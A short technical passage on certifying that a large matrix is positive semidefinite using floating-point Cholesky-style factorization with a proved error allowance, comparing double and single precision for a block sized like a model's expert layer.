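At frontier scale, exact fractions would probably take too much computation, so the check would have to use floating-point arithmetic with a proved allowance for error. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) gives a formula for that allowance. If a floating-point factorization succeeds, the matrix is positive semidefinite once the allowance is added to its diagonal. For a block with 55,000 rows (about the width of one expert layer in Kimi K3) and diagonal entries of 2, the allowance is less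 than a millionth in double precision. In single precision it is about 360, which would make the certificate useless.
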